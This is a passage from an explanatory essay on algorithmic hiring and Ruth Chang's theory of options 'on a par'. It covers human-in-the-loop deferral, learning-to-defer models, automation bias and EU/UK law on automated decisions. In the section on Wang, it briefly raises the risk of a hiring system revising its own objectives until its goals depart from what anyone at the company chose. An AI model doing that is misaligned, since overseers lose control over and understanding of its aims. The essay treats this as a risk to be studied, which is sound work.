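For Gustafsson, having a preference means being disposed to rank two options if you compared them, so completeness doesn't require you to have an opinion about every pair in advance. He compares it to a calculator, which has a method for adding numbers but doesn't store every sum. A weighted sum gives an employer a method for ranking any two candidates. The committee ranks Ben above Ana-plus if *w* is fixed at 0.45, and below her if *w* is fixed at 0.55. Either weight would protect the committee equally well from the two swaps, so this protection is no evidence that either ranking is correct.

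Even if every employer must have a complete ranking, the candidates' values may not form one. On Rabinowicz's account, if one employer is permitted to prefer Ana and another is permitted to prefer Ben, Ana and Ben are on a par. This gives a reason to doubt the argument that the values must form a complete ranking because rational preferences must be complete and must match what is better.

Predictions about behaviour don't show that leaving candidates unranked is irrational either. *Why Not Subagents* claims that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete them, though the comment on the post disputes this. Even if the claim is right, it only describes how such systems will come to act. The committee that remembers its past options is a partial example. After swapping Ana-plus for Ben, it refuses Ana, as if Ben were better than her. If it had started with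 Ben, it could have accepted Ana.

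## What changes when hard cases go to a person?

An employer who rationally leaves Ana and Ben unranked still has to hire one of them. A fixed weight or a coin flip would settle the choice without anyone reviewing it. Chang proposes that the software stop and ask a person instead.

In the version Chang proposes in *Human in the Loop!*, an automated system brings in a person when it finds a hard choice. People can already be "in the loop" in other ways. They may have to launch an autonomous weapon, for example, or be able to cancel a system's output, or type in the weights for a formula. Chang doesn't want to ban machines from making decisions. She argues that no government could enforce such a ban worldwide, and that banks' algorithms have decided for years who gets a mortgage.

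### Four outputs instead of three

A machine that compares two candidates usually has three possible answers: the first is better, the second is better, or they are equal. Chang's *Parity Model* adds a fourth, that they are on a par. In recruitment, Oxford's Faculty of Law explains in *The Parity Model*, a system under this model would apply the employer's criteria to ordinary cases and flag the hard ones for the hiring committee.

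| Pair | Output | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Cleo | Ana is better | The system ranks Ana higher |
| Cleo and Ben | Ben is better | The system ranks Ben higher |
| Ana and an identical twin | Equal | The system picks either one |
| Ana and Ben | On a par | The system flags the pair and waits |

When the committee looks at Ana and Ben again, it may notice something it had overlooked, for example that the team has three very fast workers and nobody who can settle an argument. That would be an ordinary reason to hire Ben, and he would have been the better candidate all along. Chang is interested in cases where the committee has considered every such reason and still finds neither candidate better.

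The committee can then *commit*, which means standing behind a feature of one candidate, such as Ben's team spirit. It can also *drift*, which means choosing Ben intentionally without standing behind anything he offers. In Cheng's account of Chang's Oxford talk, a commitment adds to the value of the option you choose. If Tom, Dick and Harry are on a par as partners and you commit to Harry, he becomes the best partner for you. If you drift into a relationship with him, the three remain on a par.

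The committee's answer is supposed to shape the algorithm as well as the outcome. Oxford's description doesn't specify how, but one possibility is to narrow the range of weights. Suppose the weight on productivity can run from 0.4 to 0.6, and the committee picks Ben, who leads Ana by four points on team spirit and trails her by four on productivity. The system could then drop every weight above 0.5. Ben now ranks above Ana, because they tie at 0.5 and he has the higher total at every lower weight. Ana-plus is still unranked against him, since she trails by 6.08 to 6.8 at 0.4 and leads by 6.6 to 6.5 at 0.5. In a pool with evenly spread scores, this one decision halves the number of unranked pairs.

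The committee's commitment to team spirit also decides cases that the committee never saw. If a candidate who scores 8 for productivity and 5 for team spirit later applies alongside one who scores 5 and 8, the system ranks the second candidate higher without flagging the pair for review. Had the committee backed productivity in the first case, the system would have ranked the first candidate higher. The committee may have meant to commit to team spirit for one vacancy only, so the system needs to prompt it to specify how far a commitment extends.

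The committee also needs to be asked whether it made a commitment at all. If it drifted into hiring Ben without one, the range should stay as it was. But the record will show only that the committee hired Ben, and few committees will want to report that they drifted.

Another difficulty is whose commitment counts. Chang's main examples are people choosing their own careers and partners. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) extends the idea to organisations, which can ask whether they are committed to teamwork or to individual efficiency. But if three committee members back team spirit and two back productivity, a vote will produce a decision, yet it isn't obvious that the company has put its will behind anything. The person who has to work with Ben may also not be on the committee.

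### Why a predicted commitment isn't enough

A company with enough records could try to predict what its committee would commit to, and skip the meeting. Chang accepts that machines can make such predictions, but according to Cheng she argues that human and machine values will diverge unless the person actually commits. In her view, the reasons don't favour either Ana or Ben before the commitment. Committing to Ben creates a new reason to hire him, but predicting that the committee would commit to him doesn't, so a system that hires Ben because of a prediction relies on a reason that doesn't exist yet.

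Promises work in a similar way. Your bank may predict with 99% confidence that you would sign a loan agreement, but you owe nothing until you sign. Chang makes the stronger claim that by committing to Ben, the committee makes him a better candidate for the job, not just the person it is bound to hire. Someone who doubts this can still agree that predicting a decision is different from making it.

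Predictions from past behaviour also face a practical problem. In her *New Statesman* article, Chang says that commitments are internal acts of will, so watching what people do won't reveal exactly what they committed to. She is criticising the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal to build machines that are uncertain about their goals and learn them by observing people. If one manager hired Ben out of commitment to team spirit and another drifted into hiring him, their records would look the same, but only the first manager's choice would give any guidance about the next vacancy.

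In *Ruth Chang*, an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, the interviewer asks Chang why it matters that a machine decides a hard case if either option is acceptable. She compares the machine to well-meaning parents who choose your career, your city and your spouse. None of their choices need be bad, but you would become the person they wanted. The comparison is persuasive when the choices shape your own life, but less so when a company is filling a warehouse job. A company that lets software choose between Ana and Ben may lose some control over its own character, but the decision changes Ana's and Ben's lives most, and neither of them makes it, whether the company uses software or a person.

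The company could also commit in advance to preferring team spirit whenever two candidates are on a par, and let the software apply that policy. This would be an actual commitment, made once instead of at every vacancy. Chang could reply that a commitment made before the applicants are known can't reflect what is distinctive about them. But many people's commitments are general. Someone who has decided to put family before money, for example, doesn't decide again with each job offer.

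### What the Oxford project has produced

Chang's project has a Systemic AI Safety grant from UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funding body. The roboticist Nick Hawes co-leads the project, and the team includes engineers, a benchmarking expert and the logician Kit Fine. Oxford describes it as a one-year initiative using simplified "toy" models. The team is also prototyping an app that asks people about a choice they face, works out whether it is a hard one, and draws out possible commitments. Goodman is leading a related, early-stage project with senior British and American military figures.

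These descriptions report aims and methods but no results from real hiring committees. In the February 2026 Cherwell interview, Chang still described the redesign as something AI developers needed to do, and she expected it to be expensive. She argued that developers would obviously rebuild AI models that could not represent two options as equal, so they should do the same for parity. The comparison supports her argument less than it seems to, because software that scores applicants to six decimal places almost never produces a tie, yet few employers have asked for it to be rebuilt.

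### Goodman's hard limit

Goodman draws a more drastic conclusion from Chang's theory. He argues that if a machine-learning system must maximise a single number, and no single number can represent options on a par, then AI cannot resolve hard choices, however capable it becomes. He cites Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company DeepMind, who wants to solve intelligence and then use it "to solve everything else". Goodman thinks this is impossible on philosophical grounds alone, because some problems have no solution.

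Goodman's main example is a recruiting algorithm that is meant to be fair to men and women. The designer first has to define fairness, and Goodman cites a survey that lists more than 21 definitions, some of which conflict. Suppose an algorithm gives every applicant a score of either 0.8 or 0.2, and the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that 80% of the applicants who score 0.8 and 20% of those who score 0.2 turn out to be suitable.

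| | Applicants with 0.8 | Applicants with 0.2 | Suitable applicants | Their average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 50 | 50 | 40 + 10 = 50 | 0.68 |
| 100 women | 20 | 80 | 16 + 16 = 32 | 0.50 |

The scores are calibrated, so a given score means the same for a man as for a woman, but suitable women score much lower on average than suitable men. Raising the women's scores to close that gap would undo the calibration. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that conditions like these are incompatible except in special cases, such as when prediction is perfect or both groups have the same share of suitable people.

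Goodman concludes that the definitions are on a par, so a person must commit to one. The proof doesn't establish this. Price and safety conflict when you buy a car, but one car can still be plainly better. Goodman would need to show that neither definition is better and that slightly improving one wouldn't make it better than the other.

His conclusion is also narrower than it first appears. He says that an AI system can apply a conception of fairness once people have committed to it. If that is acceptable for fairness, it's hard to see why it would be unacceptable for productivity and team spirit. The limit would then be that people must make the commitment, and an employer could respect that without sending every hard case back to a person.

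### Wang on deferral

Wang agrees that current systems can't recognise hard choices, but thinks Chang and Goodman ask the wrong thing of them. Chang defines a hard choice by the reasons an agent has, and no known AI responds to reasons in the required sense. A well-trained self-driving car may always protect pedestrians, but it doesn't do so for the reason that they matter. Wang therefore prefers to begin with how machines select options. This doesn't refute Chang's proposal, since a system needs only to detect that two candidates are unranked, and the committee can supply the reasons.

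His practical objection is more serious. Handing every hard choice back to a person would defeat the purpose of self-driving cars, and he thinks the same is probably true of algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses. He recommends paying most attention to hard choices where decisions are infrequent and there is time to think.

Final hiring decisions meet that description, but screening thousands of applications does not. When screening, the employer only needs to review unranked pairs that fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. If Ana and Ben both get interviews, their order makes no difference yet. With three reviewers each spending 20 minutes on a pair, 50 pairs would take 50 hours of staff time, which is a lot for a junior vacancy but very little for hiring a chief executive.

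Once a system has identified a hard choice, Wang sees three ways to handle it.

| Option | What happens to Ana and Ben | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer | The committee decides | People can deliberate and commit | Time and money |
| Pick arbitrarily | The system draws lots | Fast, cheap and perhaps fairer | Nobody resolves the choice |
| Let the system resolve it | The system revises its own objectives until it prefers one | No wait for a person | The objectives become harder to control and explain |

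The third option faces what Wang calls the *Resolution Problem*. For Wang, an agent resolves a hard choice by moving from having no preference to having one, through deliberation that changes the agent. Someone torn between careers may reconsider what matters to her and decide she wants one of them. Drawing a random number or applying a fixed weight selects a candidate without resolving the choice in this sense. Some experimental systems can modify their own reward models, but people design the rules for those modifications, for their own purposes. Wang takes it as given that no current system can revise its objectives as people revise theirs.

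It is also unclear whether anyone should want an algorithm that could resolve hard cases. A hiring system that resolved the case of Ana and Ben might develop a lasting preference for team spirit that nobody at the company had chosen. Wang lists the risk that the system's goals would depart from ours, and the possibility that people should always make some trade-offs themselves. But he also suggests that if an AI agent could ever be accountable for its choices, it would have to resolve hard cases, because randomising breaks the link between the agent and the result. He calls this "a big 'if'". It seems irrelevant to hiring, since the employer is accountable whether it uses a lottery or a formula.

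The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that it is sometimes welcome when machines leave nobody clearly responsible for a decision. Competing moral demands can make every option regrettable, and deciding is a burden. A manager who must dismiss one of two old colleagues, for example, might reasonably prefer not to choose. But the colleague who loses the job may want somebody to be accountable for the decision.

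### Learning to defer

Computer scientists have their own methods for deciding when a machine should hand a case to a person. In *selective prediction*, a model makes a prediction only when its confidence is high enough. C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in 1970. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and *c* for withholding a prediction, the model should withhold its prediction whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than *c*.

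*Learning to defer*, which David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel developed in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), also takes account of the person who receives the case. Training aims to minimise the average of

- the model's errors, on the cases it keeps
- the person's errors plus the price of a referral, on the cases it refers

The model should refer a case to a person only if its own chance of error exceeds the person's by more than the cost of a review divided by the cost of a mistake. Suppose the task is to predict whether an applicant will pass a probation period, a mistake costs $10,000 and a review costs $1,000. The model should then refer an applicant only if its chance of error is more than 10 percentage points higher than the person's.

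| Applicant | Model's chance of error | Person's chance of error | Expected cost if the model decides | Expected cost if it refers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05 | 0.15 | $500 | $2,500 | Keep |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.15 | $4,000 | $2,500 | Refer |
| Third | 0.40 | 0.38 | $4,000 | $4,800 | Keep |

The model's uncertainty is the same for the second and third applicants, but a person can help only with the second. Selective prediction would treat the two cases alike.

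Referring uncertain forecasts to a person is a sensible way to reduce errors, but it does not identify hard cases. A model might predict both Ana's future sales and Ben's ratings from colleagues with 99% confidence. It would then refer neither forecast, even though choosing between Ana and Ben is hard. It might also refer an applicant whose CV is illegible, although a legible copy would show that she is clearly the best in the pool.

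The employer could train the model to predict which candidate the committee would choose. If the committee's past decisions on pairs like Ana and Ben split evenly, the model would have a 50% chance of error and would refer the pair to a person. But it would also refer exact ties. And if the committee had chosen people like Ana over people like Ben 95% of the time, out of habit or prejudice, the model would confidently choose Ana and not refer the pair.

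Measuring errors by how much worse the chosen candidate is doesn't justify referral either. If neither candidate is better, neither choice is an error, so a person has nothing to correct and any penalty for referral is too high. Under this objective, a system that recognised an unranked pair perfectly would never refer it. The case for referral has to rest on something other than accuracy, namely what Chang says about commitment.

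### What people do with the cases they get

The research on formulas and experts described earlier suggests that a committee is unlikely to predict performance better than the software. *Hiring, Algorithms, and Choice* (Bhargava and Assadi, 2024) reviews similar evidence on interviews. Decisions based on interviews explain at most 10% of the variation in job performance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. In a 1947 study, predictions that combined test scores with interviews were 30% worse than predictions from test scores alone.

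Another study, from 1981, compared 24 applicants whom Yale's medical school had accepted after an interview with 27 whom it had rejected after one. Both groups attended the same other medical schools, and they did not perform significantly differently. People usually conclude that the interviews were useless, though the samples are small. Another explanation is that most of the applicants who reached the interview may have been about equally good, or impossible to rank against each other. In that case the committee could not have chosen much better, and its preferences determined who could go to Yale.

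Letting people overrule a formula whenever a case seems special also tends to make results worse, according to the research that Bhargava and Assadi cite. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found the same pattern in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), a study of a job test for low-skilled service work at 15 companies. New employees stayed about 15% longer after the companies introduced the test, but managers who more often hired against its recommendations ended up with people who left sooner. Chang's proposal avoids part of this problem because the system chooses which cases go to the committee, so a manager can't overrule it when it ranks Ana above Cleo.

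Even so, a person who receives a case may just follow the machine's recommendation. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 occupations, some with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with ones that favoured no race, people chose applicants of different races at similar rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. This deference is called *automation bias*, and better software may make it worse. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each. Those with the higher-quality AI were less accurate than those with the lower-quality one, because they paid less attention.

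The committee is therefore unlikely to make a real choice if the system flags a hard case but still shows the scores. If members see Ana at 6.75 and Ben at 6.35, most will probably choose Ana. The system should show the two applications without totals and vary which comes first.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a related theoretical study in which an algorithm recommends a subset of options and a person picks from it. Together they outperform either one alone more easily when the person is more accurate than the algorithm. This makes it harder to improve accuracy by combining them in hiring, where the formula is often more accurate.

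Discrimination is a more specific danger in hard cases. In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (2004), Michael Norton, Joseph Vandello and John Darley asked male students to choose a manager for a construction company, where one applicant had more education and the other more experience. When the applications didn't reveal gender, 76% chose the one with more education, and 75% did when that applicant was a man and the other a woman. When the more educated applicant was a woman and the other a man, only 43% chose her, and the students attached less importance to education.

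The students could prefer the man without ignoring anyone's qualifications, by deciding that the quality he had was the one that mattered. Chang asks a committee to make the same kind of decision when it commits to productivity or team spirit, and nothing in the record would show that gender had influenced the commitment. If the system then narrows its weight range, it will apply the bias to every later applicant.

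In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen found the same kind of shifting standards, along with a promising remedy. Discrimination disappeared when people committed to their hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender. A hiring system could likewise have the committee decide whether four points of team spirit should outweigh four points of productivity before showing it Ana's and Ben's names. This is commitment in a more ordinary sense than Chang's, but a committee can still put itself behind team spirit without knowing which candidate has it.

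### Does it matter who chooses?

Bhargava and Assadi ask why employers should interview anyone if people are no better than software at predicting performance. Their answer draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who distinguished three reasons for wanting an outcome to depend on your own choice.

*Instrumental* value is the most familiar. If you choose the colour of your car, you are more likely to get one you like. *Representative* value comes from what a choice expresses. A present for your partner means something because you chose it, even if your partner would have chosen better. *Symbolic* value concerns your standing. If a sleep specialist sets an adult's bedtime, the adult may sleep better but has reason to feel insulted.

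Bhargava and Assadi concede that algorithms may do better on the first kind of value. They argue that people who choose their colleagues still get the other two kinds, and lose them if they leave the choice to software. They don't claim that these two always outweigh accuracy, since finding the right person may matter more when hiring an airline pilot. They suggest that an algorithm could do the initial screening and a member of the organisation could make the final choice.

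Their argument is strongest for unranked pairs, although they don't discuss these. When one candidate is better, a team that chooses for itself may pick the worse one, so the employer has to decide how much quality to give up to let the team choose. Neither Ana nor Ben is better, so the employer gives up no quality by letting the team choose between them. If there is any value in the team picking its own colleague, the employer gains it and loses only the time the decision takes.

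The value of having a person choose depends on who that person is. Ben's future teammates have a good claim to make the choice, stronger than that of a personnel manager in another city. Bhargava and Assadi accept that leaving the decision to an outside recruitment agency loses the same value as leaving it to an algorithm. They also allow that most employees have no say in hiring, so being left out needn't insult anyone. Sometimes it is better not to choose. If Ben is the manager's close friend, she may prefer a lottery so that nobody suspects her of favouring him.

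*Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) describes a similar dispute in law between "humanists", who think people have a right to a human decision, and "machinists", who reply that people have a right only to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. The machinist reply has less force for Ana and Ben, because choosing one is no better than choosing the other. A machinist could still ask for a better procedure, one that is quick, consistent and unbiased, and there is a strong case that a lottery is such a procedure.

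If committees at different companies decide differently, Ben has a chance somewhere, but independent lotteries would give him that chance without the prejudice. A committee can add a reason that its members are prepared to give Ben if he loses, though a committee that drifts into a decision has no such reason. Whether using a committee is worth the extra hour and the risk of bias depends on whether its members have one.

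### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It mentions online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Exceptions include explicit consent, but the applicant can then usually demand that a person intervene, and can contest the decision. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor's ranking of job applicants, even when a recruiter formally makes the decision.

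Britain has loosened its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, employers can make most of their significant decisions about applicants by automated means alone if they inform the applicants and let them comment on the decision, have a person intervene and contest the result. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as health records. A decision is exempt from these rules only if a person was meaningfully involved in it, and the Information Commissioner's Office doubts that many employers meet that standard.

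The EU's AI Act will go further. It treats software as high-risk if it filters job applications or evaluates candidates. Developers will have to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and employers will have to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those people must be able to interpret the output correctly, guard against automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July and postponed them to December 2, 2027 for hiring systems, as The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

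New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires an annual bias audit and notice to applicants, but it doesn't require a person to review the tool's results.

None of these laws requires a system to report that neither of two candidates is better. They are mainly meant to protect people from errors, discrimination and decisions they can't challenge. A trained recruiter with full authority could look at Ana's 6.75 and Ben's 6.35, find no mistake and approve the order, without knowing that a weight of 0.45 instead of 0.55 would have reversed it. The AI Act will require that recruiters can interpret the output correctly, and there is a good argument that this recruiter can't. Regulators could use that requirement to make vendors show how much a ranking depends on its weights.
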